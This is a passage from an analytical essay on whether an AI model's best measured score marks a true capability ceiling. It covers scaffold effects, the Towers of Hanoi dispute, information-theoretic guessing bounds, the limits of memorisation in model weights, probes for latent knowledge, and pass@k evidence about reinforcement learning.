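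The harnesses differ in what they keep between requests to the model. With the Standard harness, which works with any developer's models, Astra could carry forward notes it had selected. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning, and it condenses long conversations so earlier work stays usable.

The adapter run scored higher and cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra ran at maximum reasoning with the Standard harness and at a lower setting, high, with the adapter, which should have favoured the Standard harness. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

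More computation with the Standard harness might have raised the model's score, but a lack of computation was evidently not its main limitation. The adapter also doesn't appear to have given the model any information about the games, since it preserves the model's own earlier work. It does require a kind of access that a text-only service might not offer. A ceiling of 62.7% for methods limited to the Standard harness's notes would therefore be compatible with the 99.9% score, though nobody has shown that 62.7% is the best possible score even with those notes.

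Both harnesses existed on the day of the test, unlike in the cases where a later method beat an old score. The 37-point gap shows how much the results of two reasonable methods can differ. Such a gap can also be mistaken for progress between models. TNW reports that a widely repeated comparison compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness.

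### The collapse on the Towers of Hanoi

The dispute over the Towers of Hanoi began with an explicit claim about limits. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 moves for five disks and 255 for eight.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this and three other puzzles to four models trained to reason at length before answering: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Claude almost always solved the puzzle with five disks but rarely solved it with eight or more. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to use fewer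 reasoning tokens, although most runs were well below the token limit. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues thought these results might reflect a fundamental limit on what more reasoning at inference time can achieve.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that appeared within the month, attributes the failures to limits on output length and to puzzles that had no solution. Its acknowledgments credit the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Output length can matter for puzzles with many disks, but it is a weak explanation for failures at eight. If each move takes ten tokens to write, 255 moves need 2,550 tokens, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000.

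Accumulated errors explain the drop better, but not if the error rate per move is constant. A model that solves the 31-move puzzle 95% of the time would then solve the 255-move puzzle about 66% of the time. For accuracy to fall to nearly zero, errors must become more frequent as the transcript grows, or the model must stop following the procedure.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) removed the transcript by using a scaffold, MAKER, that calls the model separately for each move. Each prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. *LEAD* (2026), a later paper on long chains of reasoning, uses the same one-move-per-call scheme as a baseline because it prevents errors from building up in a shared context.

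MAKER then corrects errors by voting. For every move, it collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of all the others. If each answer is right with probability p, and if in the worst case all the wrong answers agree, then

probability of choosing the right move = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 99.9% and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. A puzzle with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, so the chance of finishing without an error is about 99.9%. Without voting, that chance would be about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. The number of votes needed per move grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

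The formula assumes that errors are independent, and it would fail on a move that the model usually gets wrong. MAKER therefore discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because Meyerson and colleagues found that such answers often came from confused reasoning. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. With k = 3, the system solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

The result undermines the suggestion of a fundamental limit, since a system built from a language model can go far beyond the point of collapse by using more compute in a different way. It doesn't contradict what Shojaee and colleagues measured, because the methods differed in almost every respect. Each of their attempts had to produce the whole solution in one go, while MAKER needed at least three answers for each of a million moves, or more than three million calls. The strategy in MAKER's prompt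 can't by itself explain the difference, because Shojaee and colleagues also supplied the algorithm and saw no improvement.

The two papers also used different models. The million-move run used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training, which the Apple team had not tested. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which also divided the puzzle into smaller parts, used another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. So these papers do not compare earlier and later methods on the same weights. The closest link is o3-mini, which appears in both the Apple paper and the MAKER paper. In one-move tests, it made fewer errors than any other proprietary model that Meyerson and colleagues tried. By their formula, it should also solve the 20-disk puzzle if its errors are independent enough. Meyerson's team chose gpt-4.1-mini because it was much cheaper to run.

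The million moves also show less about the weights than they may seem to. As Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, a program of a few lines can solve the Towers of Hanoi without a model. They wanted to test whether a model can carry out a plan reliably, not whether it can devise one. Giving the models the plan may not have helped them much, since it was the one language models proposed most often when the prompt contained none. But people had decided how to divide the task into steps. The team also ran preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, in which the models had to find the steps themselves, and calls the results promising.

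### How much the induction supports

Failed attempts to improve on a plateau are less likely to be published than successful ones. If researchers tried to improve on a hundred plateaus, succeeded with forty, and published every success but only one in ten failures, a reader would find forty successes and six failures. The reader might conclude that attempts succeed 87% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. Lifland and colleagues warn of a related bias, that papers tend to present the tasks on which their method works best. Even the successful papers include tasks without gains. Step-by-step prompting did not help with common-sense questions, and a model that had learned to use a translation system was no better at translation.

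This bias makes past cases a poor basis for estimating how often best scores will be beaten, or by how much. It matters less to the argument against treating a best score as a ceiling, because one method that reliably beats the score shows that it wasn't a ceiling, however many other methods have failed.

A more serious worry is that some methods succeed because people wrote knowledge of the task into them. Kojima and colleagues ran a comparison that helps measure this. With worked examples of arithmetic reasoning in the prompt, text-davinci-002 solved 88.2% of the MultiArith problems. With worked examples of common-sense reasoning instead, it solved 27.0%. With only the general sentence "Let's think step by step", it solved 78.7%. Most of the improvement on this benchmark therefore didn't require arithmetic examples, though the last ten points or so did. MAKER's prompt is much more specific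 to its task. Under a tight limit on outside information, the short general prompt is therefore much stronger evidence than MAKER's that testers had underrated the weights.

The induction would also be weaker if old models had stopped improving after long study. Aaron Scher, a researcher in AI governance, thinks this has happened to only a few models. In his view, the last ones whose capabilities people fully elicited were probably the BERT family, which Google introduced in 2018, and before them ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015. Thousands of researchers spent years trying to get these models to do different tasks. Today a base model stays current for a little under a year, and the versions built on it for a few months, so researchers move on long before they run out of ideas.

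If Scher is right, plateaus can last, and the claim that every apparent limit is eventually exceeded is too strong. But as with any other plateau, the evidence that BERT can't be improved further is that a long search stopped finding improvements. Researchers also usually fine-tuned BERT for each task, so its history is only partly evidence about unchanged weights. Nobody has searched for improvements to recent models for as long. As an example of what remains open, Scher considers the claim that today's best systems could automate 95% of current AI research tasks if a strong team worked on it for four years with a tenth of the compute used in pretraining. He expects most people concerned about AI risk to think this is false, but he sees no way to show that it is.

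Developers may also have captured some of the easy gains through training. They now train models to reason at length before answering, so a newer model does by default much of what once required a special prompt. That would help explain why step-by-step prompting adds less to newer models, and it would make the 2022 jump on MultiArith a poor guide to how much a new prompt would add today. Astra's two scores show that training has not captured every such gain, at least where a task runs over many requests and the scaffold determines what the model can remember.

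These cases show that the best score so far, even after a reasonable effort, can be far below what the same weights can do. They do not show that a fixed model has no ceiling, because in nearly all of them the weights and the input together already contained enough to reach the answer, and the earlier method failed to use it. An arithmetic problem includes everything that determines its answer, a player can learn the games' rules by exploring, and the MAKER prompt includes the strategy. None of these methods would help a model guess a random twelve-digit code that it had never seen.

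## Knowledge the weights lack and the limits of information

The random twelve-digit code is the most promising candidate for a bound that holds for future methods. A method can combine the information a system holds in new ways, but it can't create information about a number drawn at random elsewhere. Probability theory therefore gives an exact limit on how often guessing succeeds. The limit covers methods nobody has invented, because its proof assumes nothing about how a method chooses its guesses.

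### The guessing bound

The bound uses min-entropy, which measures how hard an answer is to guess on the first try. Min-entropy depends on the probability of the most likely answer, given everything the system can access: the weights, the prompt, the scaffold, and any files or tools.

min-entropy H = −log₂(probability of the most likely answer)

If the system holds the answer, H is 0. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of min-entropy, and a random 40-bit code, with about 1.1 × 10^12 equally likely values, has 40 bits.

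The better-known Shannon entropy averages over all possible answers, so it can be high even when one answer is easy to guess. Suppose the owner of a lock picks 123456789012 half the time and otherwise draws twelve random digits. The Shannon entropy is about 21 bits, but the min-entropy is only 1 bit, because the best first guess opens the lock half the time. A language model can learn from its training data how people tend to choose codes, so a code that a person made up may have much lower min-entropy than a random one, even if nobody ever published it.

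If a method makes k guesses and a checker answers yes or no to each, then

probability of success ≤ k × 2^−H

This limit holds because every reply before the first correct guess is "no". Until it reaches the right answer, a method that adapts to the replies therefore makes the same sequence of guesses whatever the answer is, so its k guesses amount to a fixed list of k candidates. Each candidate has a probability of at most 2^−H, so the chance that the answer is on the list is at most k times that. A method that makes random choices only picks between such lists, so the same limit applies to it.

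For a 40-bit code and a million guesses, the bound is 10^6 / 2^40, or about 9 in 10 million. A code of twelve decimal digits has slightly less than 40 bits (39.86), so a million guesses at it succeed with probability one in a million. Splitting the guesses among a thousand copies of the model doesn't change the bound, because k is the total number of guesses. Longer reasoning doesn't change it either. More compute helps only by allowing more guesses, as in a search for a cryptographic key.

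The bound also shows exactly what a hint is worth. If a method receives B bits of outside information about the answer, then

probability of success ≤ k × 2^(B − H)

Somebody without the B-bit hint could guess it at random and then follow the same method. They would guess right with probability 2^−B, so their success rate would be at least 2^−B times the rate with the hint. Since the first formula limits the rate without a hint, the rate with one can be at most 2^B times that limit. Learning three of the twelve digits, about 10 bits, raises the limit for a million guesses from one in a million to one in a thousand.

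Here B needs to count only information that depends on the answer. If people choose the whole method before anyone draws the code, the prompt can be as long as a textbook and the scaffold can contain every program ever written without raising the ceiling. This makes the bound much easier to apply than a limit on the method's total length, which would have to count all of that text and code.

The bound depends on how much information the checker reveals. Suppose a faulty lock with a 12-digit code clicks whenever the next digit is right. Each click gives an attacker outside information, so they can find the digits one at a time, with at most ten tries for each. They need at most 120 tries, whereas the bound for a yes-or-no checker would suggest about 10^12. A developer who relies on the guessing bound has to make sure that error messages, response times and everything else the method can observe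 reveal only whether a guess is right.

### How much a weights file can hold

The same argument limits what training can leave behind. In effect, the weights are a hint: training reads a table of facts and produces a file of W bits, and a later method has to reconstruct the table from the file. If the table consists of N random bits, its min-entropy is N, so a single attempt recovers the whole table with probability at most

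2^(W − N)

If the table is even 100 bits longer than the file, the chance is below 10^−30. This holds for every training procedure and every inference method, as long as the method can get information about the table only through the weights.

A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes. That is enough to store about 3.2 billion random twelve-digit codes in a fixed order, so a registry with one such code for each of eight billion people would not fit.

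The limit is looser if the method only has to answer most questions correctly. Suppose the table holds random yes-or-no answers and the file is half as long. Storing half the answers and guessing the rest gives 75% accuracy, but an encoding that spreads small errors over the whole table can get close to 89%, which is the exact limit. With a file a tenth as long as the table, the limit is still about 68%. Guesses at twelve-digit codes are almost never right, so the limit for them stays close to the ratio of the file's length to the table's. For the registry of eight billion people, the limit is about 43% of the entries.

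Researchers have also found that models store far less information in practice than their file size allows. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies with randomly chosen birth dates, universities, employers and other details. Because the details were random, they could calculate how many bits a model must hold to reproduce them as accurately as it did. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless filler and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20.

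Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random token strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how much having the trained model shortens an encoding of those strings. The saving averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 bits with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the size of the model file added little. A later experiment with random labels, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines two earlier results into a range of 2 to 4 bits.

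Applied to a model with 8 billion parameters, these figures give very different totals:

| Basis | Bits per parameter | Total bits | Random twelve-digit codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the file | 16 | 128 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit training | 3.51 | 28 billion | 700 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 presentations | 2 | 16 billion | 400 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 presentations | 1 | 8 billion | 200 million |
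| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 6.3 billion | 160 million |

Only the first row gives a ceiling. The others describe what particular training procedures put into the weights and what the researchers could then read out. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* states that its maxima are amounts a model did store, not upper limits for the architecture. Morris and colleagues measured stored information from the model's output probabilities, so they didn't count anything in the weights that doesn't affect those probabilities. The models they trained on random strings had fewer than 7 million parameters, so applying the figure to a model with 8 billion is a large extrapolation.

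The storage bound limits only the total information a model can hold, so it is weak evidence that a particular fact is missing. A page of 3,000 characters takes up at most 24,000 bits, about one five-millionth of the 128-billion-bit file. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Showing that a model lacks one dangerous page requires evidence about that page, which the file size does not provide.

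### Cases that look the same to the system

Information can also be missing from the input. Liu proves a theorem about pairs of situations that a system can't tell apart. Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and a system has to say which side is up. The photograph of the cup is the same in both cases, so the system says "heads" with the same probability, q, in both. It is right with probability q when the coin shows heads and with probability at most 1 − q when it shows tails. If both cases are equally likely, the average accuracy is at most

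(q + 1 − q) / 2 = 1/2

Liu's paper is an unreviewed preprint, but this theorem is easy to check because the argument above is short and complete. The theorem is a special case of the guessing bound, since the answer has 1 bit of min-entropy and the system gets one guess.

Real tests mix such pairs with ordinary questions. If 30% of the questions in a test belong to indistinguishable pairs with opposite answers, and the system answers every other question correctly, its average accuracy can be at most 85%. The pairs would then explain a plateau at 85%, and no new method could exceed it with the same input. For most plateaus on published benchmarks, nobody has shown that unsolvable pairs are the cause.

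Two inputs count as identical only if everything that reaches the system is the same, including file names, the order of the questions and the time of day. If all the tails photographs have slightly larger files, a scaffold that can see file sizes can score 100%. The weights matter as well, because the two cases are no longer equally likely for a model that memorised the test's answers during training.

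Liu extends the theorem to tasks that change over time, which makes it useful for detecting leaks. If the mix of cases shifts so that the probability of any event changes by at most ε, the best possible accuracy can rise by at most ε. If the original limit is 50% and the shift is at most 5 percentage points, the new limit is at most 55%, so a system that reliably scores 60% must have gained new evidence or a new means of acting on it.

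One extra bit can remove the limit entirely. In another of Liu's examples, the answer depends on whether two random bits are equal. A system that receives only the first bit can do no better than chance, or 50%, while one that receives both can always be right. But the example also includes a badly built system that receives both bits and scores 0%, because the only rule it can carry out within its budget is always wrong. A particular system may therefore fail to benefit from new information even when that information raises the best achievable accuracy.

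### Whether the knowledge is really missing

These bounds apply only if the answer is uncertain given everything in the weights, including information nobody has yet extracted. A wrong answer is poor evidence of that, because the model may hold the relevant fact without stating it. Several studies have looked for such unstated facts.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study. It tested instruction-tuned versions of three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model answered about 1,700 questions without access to other sources. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. These answers are hard to guess, and the team kept only questions with a single correct answer.

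For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and 1,000 random samples. Another language model marked the answers, and the team checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand. If the reference answer was missing from the samples, which happened for 64% of the questions on average, they added it to the candidates.

They then measured how well different scoring methods rank the candidates. Their measure of knowledge, K, is the share of all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which made eight pairs. Scoring each answer by Gemma's probability of generating it ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, so K was 3/8. Asking Gemma whether each answer was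 correct, and scoring it by the probability of a yes, gave 5/8.

Both scores use only the probabilities a model outputs. The team compared them, and a length-adjusted version of the first, with a probe that estimates from a model's activations whether an answer is correct. On the bus question, the probe ranked all eight pairs correctly. Across the three models, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best of the other scores. This is a relative gap, so a K of 0.5 would become 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, where asking the model to check an answer already worked fairly well.

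On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the model never produced a correct answer, but the probe ranked the true answer above every incorrect candidate once the team added it to the list. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test that also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%. A tester who saw 1,000 failures could reasonably have concluded that the model didn't contain the fact.

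In practice, choosing the sample with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. If the true answer was always among the candidates, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%. The difference of about 8 points comes from questions where the models failed to generate the correct answer but the probe would have picked it.

#### What a probe can show

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about which answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 separate questions and removed overlaps with the test facts, so it learned a general rule for reading the activations rather than the test answers themselves. They also made it hard for the probe to succeed just by favouring answers the model was likely to give. The correct answer in its training examples was the model's first choice, so a probe that had learned only to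 prefer likely answers would have ranked a never-sampled answer low.

But recognising an answer takes less information than producing it. Picking the right name from 100 equally plausible candidates takes about 6.6 bits, while picking one person out of eight billion takes about 33. The team supplied the true answer, and the probe only had to rank it above the wrong answers the model had produced. A probe might also do this partly by detecting which names belong to real people or companies, regardless of the question. The result shows that the models contained some information about the facts, but possibly much less than they would need to answer unaided.

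Such classifiers may be detecting which questions are hard. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) reports that a probe can often predict whether one model's answer is correct from a different model's activations, and models tend to fail on the same questions. On questions where the models disagreed, a probe on the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% over a probe on another model's activations for facts, and none for mathematics. Gekhman and colleagues' measure is less exposed to this problem because it compares answers to the same question.

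A failed probe shows much less. Theirs was linear, so it could only add up activations with fixed weightings, and it read a single layer. A more complex classifier, or one that read a different layer, might find information that theirs missed. As they point out, one working probe is enough to demonstrate hidden knowledge, and they didn't search for the best one.

Their results also suggest a method they did not test. A scaffold could take a public list of every record label, score each entry with the probe and return the highest. The list doesn't link musicians to labels, so it adds almost no outside information about the answer. If the probe could pick out the true label among tens of thousands of names, the model would correctly answer questions it had answered wrongly in all 1,000 samples.

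#### Cues and longer reasoning

A small cue can also bring out facts. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters the first token of the correct answer and had them complete the rest. On English questions with answers at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model.

The guessing bound shows why this alone doesn't prove that the models held the facts. If a model had a 1% chance of giving the right answer, a 7-bit cue could be enough to raise that to 100%, and a single token can carry more than twice as many bits. Sok and colleagues give the example of someone asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, who can guess Paris if told that it begins with "P", without knowing anything about the Games.

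They therefore ran a control that paired questions with the same type of answer. Each question was given both its own first token and its partner's, matched for how probable the model had rated them beforehand. If the cue only narrowed down the guesses, then on a question whose answer is Paris, the model should continue "P" and the "L" from London with equal confidence. Four models continued the correct token more confidently on 60% to 67% of the questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. So the weights did contain information about the right answer, though for many questions the signal was weak or absent.

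Finding the right start without help was harder. When the team had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters for each question, at least one candidate was correct for two-thirds of the questions. But choosing by confidence helped little, because the model was usually more confident in its own wrong start.

Larger models seem to hold most of the Wikipedia facts tested in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 13 models the text leading up to each of 2,150 facts and counted a fact as encoded if the model usually completed it correctly without reasoning first. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. A fact counted as known only if the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly, including two that reversed the direction, such as asking which band played at a certain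 club instead of which club the band played at. The same models failed this test for about a quarter to a third of the facts when they answered directly, and for 11% to 12% when they could reason first.

Reasoning helped mainly with facts the models had encoded. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that direct answers had missed, but only 5% to 20% of the facts that had failed the encoding test. This is roughly consistent with the information bounds, since reasoning can bring out stored facts more easily than it can replace missing ones. However, the encoding test gives the model a passage to complete, so some completions may be inferred from the passage rather than recalled, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

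Even with a complete copy of the training data, searching for a sentence and finding nothing doesn't show that a model lacks information about the sentence's content. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model only on Classical Chinese texts and tested it on 92 real historical events and 92 invented ones. The model's perplexity, which is higher for text to which it assigns a lower probability, was 2.39 times as high for the invented events. Yet the full wording of the real events appeared at most once in the training data. The separate names, dates and phrases appeared more often, and the model had evidently learned which ones belong together.

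#### What tests can say about min-entropy

A success puts an upper limit on min-entropy. If a method succeeds with probability s in k guesses, the guessing bound can be turned around to give

H ≤ log₂(k / s)

If a model gives the right answer once in a thousand attempts, the answer has at most about 10 bits of min-entropy, H, given the model. A capability ceiling requires H to be high, but failed attempts put no lower limit on H. Testing can therefore refute a ceiling but can't establish one.

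Evidence that an answer has high min-entropy given the weights has to come from how the answer was produced. The clearest case is an answer drawn at random after training, in a place the system can't observe. The weights can't depend on that answer, even if nobody understands what they contain. An answer drawn before training can also have high min-entropy if it never reached the training data, but this relies on people having kept it secret. For an ordinary published fact, there is usually no way to establish high min-entropy.

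### Answers that can be worked out

The product of two 50-digit numbers has zero min-entropy once the question gives the numbers, because they determine it. The guessing bound therefore caps the success rate at 1, which rules nothing out. This is true even though the training data almost certainly never contained that product.

Morris and colleagues give the example of 2^100, which has 31 digits. A random number of that length would take about 103 bits to store, but a model that can multiply does not need to store 2^100. They count such an answer as generalisation instead of memorisation, because a model can produce it without having retained that training example.

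The same is true of proving a mathematical statement in a formal language. If a proof exists, a short program that checks all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find it. The statement and that program therefore determine the proof, even if it is a million pages long. If no proof exists, every method fails, whatever the weights contain.

So the length of an answer is a poor guide to how much information a system lacks. A better measure is the answer's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it, given what the system already has. A very short program can print 2^100, while for nearly all random codes no program is much shorter than the code itself. But no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, as Morris and colleagues note. Finding a short program proves that an answer can be derived, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it can't,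 because a shorter program may exist that nobody has thought of. Here again, the safe evidence is how the answer was produced, such as by a random draw.

The difference between the two cases is clear if the lock's owner publishes a hash of the twelve-digit code. A hash function turns any code into a scrambled string and is hard to run backwards, but a computer can hash all 10^12 codes and find the one that matches. At a billion codes a second, this takes less than 17 minutes. Publishing the hash reduces the code's min-entropy to about zero, so compute is the only remaining obstacle. The attacker can also check guesses without the lock, so a limit on the number of tries at the lock no longer protects the code.

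Many scientific questions are in a similar position. Nobody may have measured the melting point of a new compound, so no document contains it. Yet the laws of physics and the compound's structure determine the value, at least in principle, and a good enough calculation could estimate it. The fact that the training data lacks a measurement therefore doesn't establish a ceiling. Anybody claiming a ceiling would have to show that the calculation requires too much compute.

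The answer to a factual question can also be partly derived from related facts. Somebody who doesn't know when a composer was born may work out the decade from the composer's teachers and first performances. Calderon and colleagues have a category for facts that failed the encoding test but that a model could still produce after reasoning. They warn that some facts in this category may be encoded ones that the test missed, and that relying on reasoned guesses may lead to more false answers. The ceiling depends on how much the related facts narrow the choice. If they leave ten equally likely years, a model that never stored the date has at most a 10% chance of getting it right in one guess.

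The guessing bound therefore does not apply to most skills that worry developers. Writing working code, planning an experiment or finding a flaw in a published program requires the system to work out an answer from material it has or can be given. The bound covers facts that nothing available to the system determines, such as passwords, private records and random draws.

### How an observation removes the bound

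Even for a random code, the limit holds only while information about the code stays out of the system. If a search tool finds a web page that contains the code, B reaches 40 bits and the limit rises to 1, even if the weights, the prompt, the amount of compute and everything else about the system stay the same.

Partial information can make a secret much easier to guess. Suppose the lock has a keypad, and a photograph shows that only four of its ten keys are worn. If the code uses exactly those four digits, 14,676,024 possibilities remain, and the min-entropy drops from about 40 bits to 24. A million guesses now succeed about 7% of the time, up from one in a million before the system saw the photograph. Because the photograph doesn't show the code itself, a person reviewing it for leaked secrets might well let it pass.

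A tool can remove a limit in the same way without returning any text. A robot arm that lifts the cup reveals the coin, so the two cases no longer look identical. A calculator or theorem prover, however, only works out consequences of what it receives, so it can help with multiplication and proofs but can't lower the min-entropy of a code that is independent of its inputs and program.

The bound on guessing an unknown fact therefore holds only for a closed system. A company that runs its own model can disconnect it from the internet, control the files it receives and log every reply from the checker, and the bound will then hold against any method people later invent. The company can't guarantee this for published weights, because users will connect the model to search engines, cameras and private databases. The bound no longer applies once they get the missing fact from an outside source.

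## Whether pass@k marks a ceiling

The guessing bound doesn't help with answers that a system can work out, such as proofs and programs, so researchers looking for a limit on these usually try to measure it. They have a model attempt each problem hundreds of times and treat the ones it never solves as ones it can't solve. Their usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

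### Computing pass@k

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, its pass@k on that problem is about 9.5% at k = 1,000 and over 99.9% at k = 100,000. With a checker to pick out the right answer, a model that almost always fails on a single attempt will almost always solve the problem given enough attempts.

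Nobody knows p in advance. Testers therefore draw n samples, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k for values of k up to n. Simply using c/n in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average. The standard estimator is the share of all possible choices of k samples, out of the n, that include at least one correct answer:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers in 1,000 samples, the estimate of pass@100 is 19.0%, while the simpler method gives 18.1%.

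This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many tests. A single test can still mislead, especially when k equals n, because the estimate is then 1 if any sample succeeded and 0 otherwise. If a model solves a problem once in 64 attempts on average, it will solve the problem at least once in 63.5% of 64-sample tests. Two models with this success rate would get different results 46% of the time.

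A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, so two models' curves can cross. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem one time in ten. The first model scores 50% at every k. The second scores 10% at k = 1, overtakes the first at k = 7 and reaches 99.9% at k = 64.

### The case for a boundary

A single attempt can badly understate what a model can do, and a large k corrects for this. If the model still fails after hundreds of varied attempts, bad luck is unlikely to be the reason. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026), a paper on models that can write text in any order, treats such failures as a sign that the problem is beyond the model's intrinsic reasoning boundary.

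The boundary also matters in practice for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

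Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether RLVR gives models new abilities. They tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems before and after the training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter original model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

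They also found that the original model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and that it gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. They concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample and that the original model bounds what the trained one can do. Training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k.

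Some of the original models' successes at large k could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, the figure was 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case.

Several later papers dispute the conclusion about training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the crossing curves to problems that the original model rarely solves. Training can settle on a wrong approach to such a problem before the model produces a correct attempt. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and gets eight attempts at it per training step, all eight fail in 92% of steps. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that the model learns to solve some problems during training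 and loses the ability to solve others, so a falling average can hide gains.

*Flat-RLVR* (2026) tested one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with 256 samples per problem. Averaged over five benchmarks, 6.3% of the problems went from solved to unsolved after RLVR, and 5.4% went from unsolved to solved. Some of these changes are probably chance, since a problem the model rarely solves can be solved in one set of 256 samples and missed in another. The dispute is about what training adds, whereas a ceiling for a fixed model depends on whether any other inference method could solve, with the same weights, the problems it failed in 256 attempts.

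### Boundaries for agents

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, extend pass@k to agents that use tools. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of tool use. They define the capability boundary of a model at depth T as the set of problems for which

limit of PASS@(k,T) as k → ∞ is greater than 0

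The second dimension matters for questions such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?". The agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so one search per attempt may not be enough, however many attempts it gets.

Zhai and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a tool that searches ten paragraphs per question. With 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt, the original model solved 77 of 100 two-step questions, a version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and a version trained to imitate expert searches on the same training problems solved 73. At k = 1, the original model was ahead of the reinforcement-trained one, 36.3% to 33.5%. The curves crossed in the opposite direction from those of Yue and colleagues, and Zhai and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had expanded the model's capability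 boundary.

The evidence for an expansion is weak. The reinforcement-trained model solved five questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. If each of those six differences were a coin flip, at least five would favour the trained model 11% of the time. The paper's explanation also fits its definition badly. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to reweighting, in which training makes some of the original model's strategies more likely. But a strategy that the original model already uses, however rarely, lies inside its boundary.

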